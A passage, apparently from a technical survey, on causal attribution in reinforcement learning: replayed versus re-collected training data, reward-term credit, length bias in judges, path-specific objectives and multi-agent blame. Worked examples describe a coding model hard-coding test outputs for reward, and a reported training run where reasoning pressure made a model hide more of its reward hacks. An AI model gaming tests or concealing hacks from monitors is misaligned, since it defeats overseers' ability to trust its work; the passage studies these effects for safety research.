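If the learner collects its data again without the first experience, the probability of a 1 is about 2% when γ is 4 and 98% when γ is −4. The experience therefore raises the average outcome by 0.48 in the first environment and lowers it by 0.48 in the second. Every replay gives the same result in both environments, so no calculation based on replays can tell them apart. The researcher would need to know γ, which determines how the data respond to a change in the learner.

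### When researchers can handle the gap

One way to find the recollection effect is to use knowledge of how the learner chooses its actions. Rege shows that this works if the learner influences later data only through those actions, and not, for example, through some unknown effect of its internal state on the rewards. A researcher can then replay each recorded sequence and multiply its result by

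(probability of the recorded actions under the altered policy) / (their probability under the original policy)

In the bandit, this ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for sequences with arm 1 and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for sequences with arm 0. Reweighting the replayed results gives 0.275, the same answer as collecting the data again. Reweighting requires that the researcher know the update rule and the policy, and that the original training had some chance of producing any data the altered learner might gather.

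Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed grader seems to meet the main condition, because a language model affects the later data only through the answers it writes. But the method averages over many ways training could have continued, while a developer usually has only one recorded run. The ratio is also a product over every later action, so a few sequences can dominate the average in a long training run.

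A low learning rate also narrows the gap. For the bandit, Rege proves that the difference between the recollection effect and the average replay effect is at most

L(T − t) / (16c³) × ηₜ × (sum of later learning rates)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate when the experience occurs, T − t is the number of later rounds, p always stays between c and 1 − c, and L is the most the outcome can change per unit of p. If all the learning rates are equal, the bound is proportional to the square of the learning rate, while the replay effect is generally proportional to the learning rate itself, so replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is low. The theorem requires learning rates below 1, but the proof of the sign flip uses a second learning rate above 1.

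The bound also grows quickly with the length of training. With c = 1/4, L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the replay effect can be at most 0.01 in size. The bound on the gap is 0.0004 with one later round but 4 with 100, which is too large to be useful. The true gap may be much smaller, but a low learning rate alone doesn't make replay reliable over a long run.

A third approach lets the altered learner gather its own data for only D rounds after the experience. After that, the data come from the original learner's behaviour, although the altered learner keeps training on them. Setting D to 0 gives the average replay effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection.

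The error from stopping after D later rounds depends on how much of the change in the learner survives into later rounds, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the outcome varies with the data. Suppose the first later round could contribute at most 0.1 to the gap, and that limit shrinks by 10% each round. The error is then at most 0.9^D, so 44 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.01. If changes in the learner don't shrink over time, a short window may miss most of the effect.

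### Attribution within one round of training

Practical methods mostly avoid fully re-collecting experience, which requires rerunning the rest of training many times. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between gathering a batch of experience and training on it. They examined one round at a time, because the data within a round are fixed. Their score, based on TracIn, estimates effects on either the probability of a chosen action or the expected reward.

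They found that the most harmful records usually contained bad estimates of an action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average action. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, many of these estimates had the wrong sign, so training encouraged poor moves. They also traced how a simulated driver learnt to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records favoured slowing down or discouraged other actions, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one being explained.

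Hu and colleagues then removed the records with harmful scores before each round's training. Across several games and control tasks, the filtered training needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. When they trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied a similar filter to PPO training of language models on reasoning tasks. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, such as an answer written by a language model. The method beat standard PPO while using less computation.

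These results show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not that they predict an experience's effect on the final model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, and warn that the errors from ignoring changes in later data may grow exponentially over many rounds. Rege interprets their method as a stand-in for re-collecting data over a short window.

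### Attribution across rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow an experience's effect through later rounds. Their formula for each training step is

new shift = (I − ηH) × previous shift + B × shift at the start of the round

The shift is the change in the model's parameters caused by reducing the experience's weight. The first term is the same shrinkage as with a fixed dataset, where H describes the curvature of the loss. The second term is the sampling effect, since B estimates how a changed policy alters the data it gathers and therefore the next update. Dropping the second term gives a replay method.

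They compared both versions with the results of actually removing data and gathering new rollouts. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | TracIn | Without sampling term | With sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a simulated walking robot) | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake (the frozen lake game) | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

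The robot figures are rank correlations for removing groups of records, while the FrozenLake figures are ordinary correlations for removing single records. The sampling term made almost no difference for the robots but seemed to help in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. This fits Rege's result that the gap shrinks with the learning rate. But the estimate of 0.461 has a standard error of 0.16, so the improvement in FrozenLake is uncertain. All these tests covered only two rounds, so differences in the data had little time to build up.

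Liu and colleagues also found reversals over time. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, two samples that stabilised the craft looked harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial over a longer one. This may not be the reversal in Rege's theorem, because a longer horizon includes more training updates, which can reverse an effect even if the later data stay the same.

They then used the version without the sampling term to filter data, in a method called RINSE. RINSE trains the model for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then goes back to the start and retrains on the same data with the most harmful records removed. On average, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary training to reach the same performance. It also reduced GPT-Neo's toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. Replay suits RINSE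 because the method retrains on recorded data, but a developer who wants to know why the final model behaves as it does needs recollection.

Rege points out that two other methods for language models estimate different things. CROPI estimates influence from previously collected answers, without generating new ones. RFT-Inf estimates how removing a sample from the dataset would change the final training reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one occurrence of that sample.

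### Evidence from language models

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that led to a behaviour whose cause was known. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was first shown ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up answer "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

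In an earlier, closely matched experiment, the bonus was available throughout training. Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that had received the bonus, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change this share, so the rollouts that received the bonus had caused part of the behaviour.

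Attribution methods did not reliably find those rollouts. About 40% of the rollouts they selected were correct, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The methods were finding the steps at which the model learnt something, rather than the rollouts that taught it to write "QZXBT".

Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, newly generated by a saved copy of the model, and corrected each score for the rollout's fluency under the model. The score ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where 50% is chance. When the second model generated another set of rollouts, its figure fell from 62% to 53%, no longer clearly better than chance. More promisingly, in all three runs the trigger word's gradient pointed partly in the same direction as a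 target built from the model's real answers.

None of these studies measures replay and recollection for the same experience in a language model. The sign flip is proved for a small bandit with a high learning rate, and these studies don't show whether or how often it happens in language-model training. Nautiyal's unreliable scores show that current estimates can be wrong, but not that replay and recollection disagree.

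A direct test would start from a saved copy of a model and leave a group of rollouts out of the next update. The researcher would then continue training in two versions, one on the recorded later rollouts and one on new rollouts that the altered model generates, and compare both with ordinary training. Both versions would need many repetitions, because random variation can hide the effect of a few rollouts. Liu and colleagues used 32 reruns for each group of records they removed, even though their robots trained for only two rounds.

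## Crediting the terms of a reward

A training reward is often the sum of several terms, such as points for finishing a task and a penalty for cheating. Designers may want to know which term produced a behaviour. The treatment for this question is one term of the reward, present or absent throughout training. Crediting single experiences doesn't answer the question, because a term affects every experience it scores.

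One common measure of a reward term's contribution is how much it adds to the finished model's score. Another is how the model's behaviour differs from that of a model trained without the term. The two measures can give completely different results.

### A penalty that the model never pays

Suppose a coding model can either solve a problem honestly or hard-code the outputs that the tests expect. The reward is 6 for an honest solution and 10 minus a penalty of 5 for hard-coding. If training finds the behaviour with the highest reward, the model solves the problem honestly and receives 6.

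The penalty contributes nothing to this score, because the model never incurs it. But without the penalty, hard-coding would earn 10, and the model would hard-code every time. So the penalty's total effect is to lower the rate of hard-coding from 100% to 0%.

To compare the two measures in the same terms, take the model's score as the outcome and its learned behaviour as the mediator:

| Score | Model works honestly | Model hard-codes |
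|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 6 | 5 |
| Without the penalty | 6 | 10 |

The penalty's total effect on the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The breakdown of the finished model's score holds the behaviour at honest work, so it gives the total direct effect, 6 − 6 = 0. Holding the behaviour at hard-coding gives the pure direct effect, 5 − 10 = −5. The indirect effect changes sign, because switching from hard-coding to honest work gains 1 point with the penalty in force and loses 4 points without it.

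A smaller penalty leads to the opposite mistake. If the penalty is 3, hard-coding earns 7, so the model hard-codes and loses 3 points each time. The penalty now contributes a lot to the score, but removing it would not change the behaviour. In this example, a penalty changes the behaviour only if it is greater than 4, in which case the model stops hard-coding and no longer incurs it.

In practice, training may not find the behaviour with the highest reward. If the model never tries hard-coding, the penalty has no total effect either, and the finished model's score looks the same as before. A record of each term's contribution during training can help distinguish these cases. If the model received penalties early on and later avoided them, the penalty may have affected what it learned, although other terms could have caused the same change.

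### Reward decomposition

Researchers first split rewards in this way to make learning more efficient. In 2017, Van Seijen and colleagues built a system that learned a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the same split could explain an agent's individual decisions, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) recounts. An ordinary value estimate mixes the reasons for and against an action into one number, and the split separates them:

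Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. Each term on the right is the part of this total that comes from one type of reward.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two kinds of explanation based on this formula. A reward difference explanation compares two actions by subtracting one action's value from the other's for each type of reward. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages.

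In the penalty example, honest work scores 4 points lower than hard-coding on the task term and 5 points higher on the penalty term, for a net lead of 1 point. The minimal sufficient explanation is the penalty alone. Reward decomposition therefore identifies the penalty only if we apply it to the action the model rejected as well as to what the finished model earns.

This comparison still doesn't show what a different training reward would have produced. Each value is for taking one action and then returning to the agent's usual policy, which the penalty helped to shape. A model trained without the penalty might choose differently at many later steps too. The estimates may also be poor for actions the agent stopped trying early in training. An earlier review, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand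 an agent's decisions, but that people need further explanation before they can act on them.

### Training without the term

The straightforward way to measure a term's total effect on behaviour is to train the model again without that term. Researchers call this an ablation study, though they remove part of the reward rather than part of the model. They need to keep the starting model and the tasks the same, and to train several times with the term and several times without it, because two runs with the same reward can produce different behaviour.

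Removing one term at a time can miss the effect of terms that back each other up. Suppose the coding model faces two separate penalties of 5 for hard-coding, one from an automatic check and one from a reviewer. If the designers remove either penalty, hard-coding earns 5 and the model still works honestly. Each penalty therefore has a total effect of zero, but if the designers removed both, the model would hard-code every time.

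A retrained model may also differ in ways that no term mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward doesn't target. They show that after each training step

change in average trait = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

For each possible answer, s is its score for the trait, Δs is any change in that score, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. If the trait is a property of the text, such as agreeing with the user, an answer's score never changes, so the second term is zero.

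Suppose a model hard-codes in 40% of attempts, and a training step multiplies the probability of each hard-coded attempt by 0.85 and that of each honest attempt by 1.1. The rate of hard-coding falls to 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34. The covariance is 0.34 − 0.40 = −0.06, which equals the change in the rate.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, they checked how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The equation closely matched the measured changes.

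This reward had a single term, for correctness, so breaking it down could not have revealed the problem. The side effect depended on the training questions as well as on the reward.

The equation doesn't assign credit to separate terms either, since ω reflects everything that influenced the training step. To credit one term, a researcher has to know how the step would have differed without it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

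### When a judge prefers longer answers

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as people would. The reward model gives each answer a single number, so there are no written terms to separate. Researchers instead ask which attributes of an answer affect its score, and they have studied length in particular.

AlpacaEval, a test for chatbots, has a similar problem. A language model judges each chatbot's answers against those of a reference model, and it tends to prefer longer ones. A chatbot could therefore improve its ranking by writing more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version that estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. They fitted a statistical model of the form

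log-odds that the judge prefers the chatbot = chatbot term + length term + question term

and then set the length term to zero. Suppose that, for some question, the chatbot and question terms add up to 0.2 and the length term is 0.8. The chatbot wins 73% of the time as things stand, but would win only 55% at equal length. The correlation with a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when they made this correction.

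The treatment is the choice of chatbot, the mediator is the difference in length, and the outcome is the judge's preference. The corrected figure is an estimate of the controlled direct effect at equal length. It is based on the answers the chatbots happened to write, so it can be wrong if something else, such as a question's difficulty, affects both an answer's length and its quality.

Whether to hold length fixed depends on what the extra words do. If a chatbot repeats itself or adds a polite summary, and the judge rewards this, length is a bias and we should remove its effect. But if a patient asks about a medicine's risks, and one answer lists all three serious risks while a shorter one lists only the first, the longer answer is better partly because it has room for the other two. Correcting for length may then remove some of the quality the test is supposed to measure. Someone choosing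 a chatbot for patients would want to know the total effect, including the effect of any useful detail that makes the answers longer.

Rewriting the answers can help tell these cases apart. If padding an answer without adding information raises its score, the judge is rewarding length itself. If condensing a long answer without losing anything useful leaves its score unchanged, the score probably came from its content.

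### Measuring an attribute by rewriting twice

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating an attribute's effect on a reward model's score even when the rewrites are imperfect. This effect is how much the score would change, on average, if the attribute changed and everything else about the answer stayed the same.

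Comparing the average scores of answers with and without an attribute can be misleading if the two groups differ in other ways. For example, if the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity.

Asking a language model to rewrite each answer removes some of these differences, but language models tend to correct typos as they rewrite. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite every answer twice, first to switch the attribute and then to switch it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other because both have gone through the same kind of clean-up.

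For example, suppose a reward model gives an answer 1 point for a positive tone and 2 points for having no typos. Both original answers contain typos, and the rewriter always corrects typos.

| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of positive tone from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | 3 (positive) | 2 (negative) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
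| Positive | 1 | 2 (negative) | 3 (positive) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The true effect is 1, but a researcher who uses a single rewrite gets an estimate that is too large for one answer and one that has the wrong sign for the other.

Reber and colleagues prove that two assumptions are sufficient for their method to give the right answer on average. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the second is that those changes add to the score separately from the attribute. In their experiments, the simpler methods picked up misleading associations and their method did not.

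The first assumption may not hold well for length. The rewriter has to leave something out to shorten an answer, and it may not restore the same details when it lengthens the answer again. The unintended changes would then differ between the long and short versions and would not cancel. The wording of the instruction also matters, since "make this longer" and "make this longer by adding examples" change different attributes.

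The estimate also depends on which answers the researcher starts with. Making a helpful answer unhelpful may change its score by a different amount from making an unhelpful answer helpful. Reber and colleagues define a separate average for each change and advise researchers to choose the one that fits their purpose.

A developer could know exactly how the reward model responds to length and still not know whether training will make answers longer. Under the Price equation, answers get longer if the ones that training makes more likely tend to be longer. If correct answers are usually long, rewarding correctness can make answers longer even when length has no effect on the reward. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this in a constructed example with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but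 had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

### When training acts on written reasoning

Google has estimated what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's researchers analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Some of the model's solutions were reward hacks, shortcuts that earn reward in a way the designers did not intend.

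| What Google measured | Change from the start to the end of training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's text | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in the model's mentions of hacking. Pressure on the reasoning can reduce these mentions indirectly, by making the model hack less, or directly, by making it write less about the hacking it does. Developers who want an honest model need the indirect effect. Here the signs of hacking became more common, so a fall in hacking cannot explain the fall in mentions.

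The share of hacks that the model doesn't mention comes closer to measuring the direct effect, because it includes only cases where the model took a shortcut. It is still inexact because the model may have taken different kinds of shortcut at the end of training than at the start, and some kinds may be easier to leave unmentioned.

The 61% fall also differs from the fall in the number of shortcuts the model disclosed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the signs in the solutions, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen by 10%, from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The two falls can differ because a model may use several hacking terms in one answer, or discuss a shortcut and then not take it.

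All these figures compare the start and end of one run, so they include the effects of everything else in training. To isolate the effect of the pressure on the reasoning, Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were not visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure caused most or all of the 61% fall. To credit the pressure with any of the 26% rise in signs of hacking, we would also need to know how those signs changed in the comparison run.

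The coding example shows how penalising the reasoning can produce this pattern. If the penalty of 5 applies only when the model admits to hard-coding in its reasoning, honest work scores 6, hard-coding with an admission scores 5, and hard-coding without one scores 10, so training favours the last of these. A breakdown of the finished model's score would again show no penalties, just as it would if the model had learned to work honestly.

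### Rewarding effects along permitted routes

Computing the reward without access to the model's reasoning closes one route by which the model can earn reward and leaves the others open. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. An agent ordinarily learns to maximise the total effect of its actions on reward, but under a path-specific objective it learns to maximise only the effect that travels along permitted routes.

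Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to write a reward for it and an agent could easily harm it by trying to change it. The method is meant for delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A system that recommends articles could earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, but its designers may be unable to say which tastes users should have. They can instead remove the system's incentive to change those tastes.

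Let a be the action under consideration, a₀ a default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. Write U(a, z) for the reward that follows if the agent takes action a and Z has the value z. The objective is

U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀))

where Z(a₀) is the value Z would have had after the default action. This is the pure direct effect of the action on reward, with the delicate part as the mediator. In a task with many steps, Z stands for the whole sequence of values it would take over time.

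Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path and earn a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns a reward of 10. For an agent with the path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, because it responds to the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to change it.

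To calculate the objective, designers have to estimate Z(a₀), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- Choose a trusted default policy and simulate how the delicate part would develop if the agent followed it. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- Use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself.
- Keep the delicate part at its current value, which is reasonable if it changes little.

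In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate part.

They tested all three in a simulation of article recommendations with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat. Each version of the objective slowed the change in preferences compared with ordinary training, but did not stop it. None caused a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

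The method's main limit is that it removes only the incentive to change something, so the agent may still change it as a side effect. If the articles that most interest a user also radicalise them, a system that only tries to choose interesting articles will still do harm. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part can withstand actions that aren't aimed at it, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

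Another limit is the recanting witness problem, which arises whenever a task has more than one step. The designers then need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to draw the causal diagram, observe the delicate part well enough to model it, and decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question.

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same method. One is to learn a model of a user's preferences and freeze it before training the system that serves the user, which amounts to holding the delicate part fixed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later proved that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal route runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. An agent trained as if no such route existed therefore has no reason to cause the outcome as a means to reward, though it may still cause it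 by accident.

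## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several agents act in turn, each one's action affects what the others do next. Suppose an AI system recommends therapies to a clinician, who can override them, and the patient dies. An investigator might ask whether the patient would have lived if the AI had made a different recommendation. The treatment, in the causal sense, is one agent's action, and the outcome is whether the patient survives. The two groups of mediators are the later actions of all the agents and the changes in the patient's condition.

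### When others respond

Whether the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently depends on the action's total effect, because everyone is free to respond to the new action. Suppose the AI recommended therapy C and the clinician accepted it. If the AI had recommended therapy E, the clinician would have rejected it and chosen a third therapy, which would have saved the patient. The AI's recommendation then has a large total effect on survival, even if E is no better for the patient than C. An investigator who looks only at the total effect will blame the AI for a difference that depends on the clinician's response.

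Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, studied this problem in a simulator of hospital care for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In runs where care had failed, they looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of such actions by the AI would have raised that chance by more than 0.75 through the clinician's later decisions alone.

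To measure an effect through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

1. **Original:** everything happens as it did.
2. **Alternative:** the AI takes a different action and everyone responds.
3. **Mixed:** the AI's actions stay as they were, but the clinician does what the clinician would have done in the alternative version.

The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed version minus the outcome of the original. Ordinary path-specific effects use only two versions and give odd results. One form is always zero for a clinician who decides only on the patient's condition, and another can be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI. In the simulator, the agent-specific effect fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely, as it should.

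### Later decisions and the state of the world

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the whole effect of an action. Let 0 be the original action and 1 the alternative. Let A(0) and A(1) be everything the agents would do later in each case, including the agent whose action we change. Then

total counterfactual effect = Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

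effect through agents = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

effect through states = Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))

These quantities are counterfactual, meaning that they concern one run that has already happened. When the later actions are the mediator, the effect through agents is the pure indirect effect and the effect through states is the pure direct effect. Like any pure direct and indirect effects, they may not sum to the total effect.

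The researchers show such a failure in a simple game. A language model instructs two robots that carry coloured objects to delivery points. Crossing a coloured cell reduces the reward, but by much less if the robot is carrying an object of the same colour. In the original run, one robot carried a pink object through pink cells. When the researchers made it pick up a green object instead, the language model sent it through green cells to the green delivery point.

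Changing only the route takes a pink object through green cells, and changing only the object takes a green one through pink cells. Given the game's penalties, each change alone lowers the total reward. But making both changes raised it from 183.2 to 199.0 in the example run, so adding their separate effects would wrongly give a negative total effect.

The remedy is to replace the effect through states with the effect of the reverse change. Start from the alternative version, keep everyone's later actions as they are there, and restore the original action:

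reverse effect through states = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(1, A(1))

The theorem is then

total counterfactual effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through states

This is Pearl's formula applied to agents and states. The reverse effect is the total direct effect with its sign changed, so the interaction counts towards the states.

### A patient with sepsis

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation. The care failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

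| Therapy at step 10 | Later decisions by the AI and the clinician | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they happened | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

Overriding the AI would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. The change in later decisions accounts for 37.4 percentage points of this (45.6% of the total effect), and the change in the patient's condition accounts for the other 44.6 points (54.4%).

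These percentages depend on the order of the steps. If we changed the therapy before the later decisions, any interaction would count towards the agents instead.

The method also divides the 0.446 among the patient's states at later steps, with nearly all of it going to step 13. Each state's score reflects how much better we could predict the reverse effect if we knew how chance events at that step would turn out. The scores therefore show where the uncertainty lies, which is not necessarily where the therapy had its effect. If nothing in the system were random, every state would score zero.

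### Sharing the agents' part

The remaining 0.374 runs through two agents, the AI and the clinician. The effect through the AI alone and the effect through the clinician alone may not sum to the joint effect, for the same reason as before.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the agents one at a time and recording how much each one changes the effect when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two agents,

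AI's score = ½ × (effect through the AI alone) + ½ × (effect through both − effect through the clinician alone)

For example, suppose the effect is 0.1 through the AI alone, 0 through the clinician alone and 0.4 through both. The AI's score is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25, and the clinician's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. Each score equals the effect through that agent alone plus half of the interaction of 0.3, so the scores sum to 0.4.

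The case for this method is that no other rule has all of these properties:

- The scores sum to the joint effect.
- An agent that never changes the effect by joining scores zero.
- Agents with equal contributions get equal scores.
- An agent's score depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they rise.

The researchers tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed runs of the sepsis simulator, again keeping only actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley values always summed to the joint effect. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the effect through every subset of agents, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sampling can approximate the values.

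An agent can score zero and still have played a part. In the robot game, the language model changed its instruction and the robot obeyed, yet the robot received the entire effect through agents and the language model received none, because the language model can't move anything itself. Its new instruction has no effect on the outcome if we hold the robot's movements fixed, and no further effect once they have changed.

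When the researchers changed the language model's pickup instruction instead of the robot's action, the total effect was the same, but all of it was now transmitted through agents. The split therefore depends on which action the investigator examines, and the method doesn't show how to find that action in a long execution log.

In the sepsis case, the action being examined is the clinician's decision at step 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that we might expect a clinician to foresee how a therapy affects a patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of an AI will respond to the change. If we leave out the AI's score for this reason, the clinician's share of the blame falls to 73.5%. The AI's later responses therefore account for 26.5% of the total effect, and the clinician's own later decisions for about 19%. The calculation does not assign the omitted 26.5% to anyone else, such as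 the AI's developer.

### What the counterfactuals assume

Even perfect records could not establish the 82% figure by themselves. Suppose 60% of patients survive with one therapy and 80% with another, and a patient has died after the first. The chance that the second therapy would have saved this patient could be anything from 50% to 100%. It is 50% if everyone who survives with the first therapy would also survive with the second, and 100% if the second would save everyone the first fails, so that its own deaths are all among patients the first would have saved.

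To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the chance factors behind different events are independent. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that a higher value of its chance factor never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever the circumstances. If survival ranks above death, the answer in the example is 50%. Observed frequencies can't confirm noise monotonicity, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce any frequencies the system might show.

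In the earlier paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even experiments can't in general determine agent-specific effects if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The proof uses the recanting witness, the variable that must take two values at once.

In tests on a game whose true causal model was known, assuming the wrong ranking could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulator, average results looked similar under five other rankings, but the figures for an individual patient could still change. Developers of software agents may be able to avoid the assumption by recording every random choice and rerunning events exactly.

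### Responsibility and blame

A total effect can also miss an agent's responsibility. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, so each vote has a total effect of zero. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this by asking how much else would have to change before one person's act became decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

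An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent's act. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1. If an act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0.

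An agent's degree of blame also depends on what it knew, because it is the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

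Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care about what an agent should have known. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure dies after a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for such patients. The doctor has no blame relative to their actual beliefs, but if the danger was well documented, they have a high degree of blame relative to the beliefs a careful doctor would have held. The 73.5% in the sepsis case also varies with the beliefs we choose, which is a weakness, since people may disagree about what the clinician should have foreseen about the AI.

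Causal shares may also differ from moral ones. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, compares two pairs of assassins who each fire one bullet at a victim without knowing about each other. In the first case, one bullet is enough to kill, as in the either-or system. In the second, the victim is hardy and dies only because both bullets hit, as in the both-needed system. The table compares three measures of one person's part in each outcome.

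| One person's part | Total effect | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winning voter, 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| A winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| An assassin, one bullet enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An assassin, both bullets needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Only the Shapley values sum to 1, but they are the same for both pairs of assassins. Bernstein argues that our intuitions about the pairs conflict. If causing a death means supplying what kills the victim, each assassin is fully responsible when one bullet is enough, and only partly responsible when the death takes two. If it means making a difference to whether the victim dies, each assassin is more responsible when the death takes two. Bernstein concludes that the idea that moral responsibility is proportional to causal responsibility is ambiguous, with no clear rule for choosing between the two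 readings.

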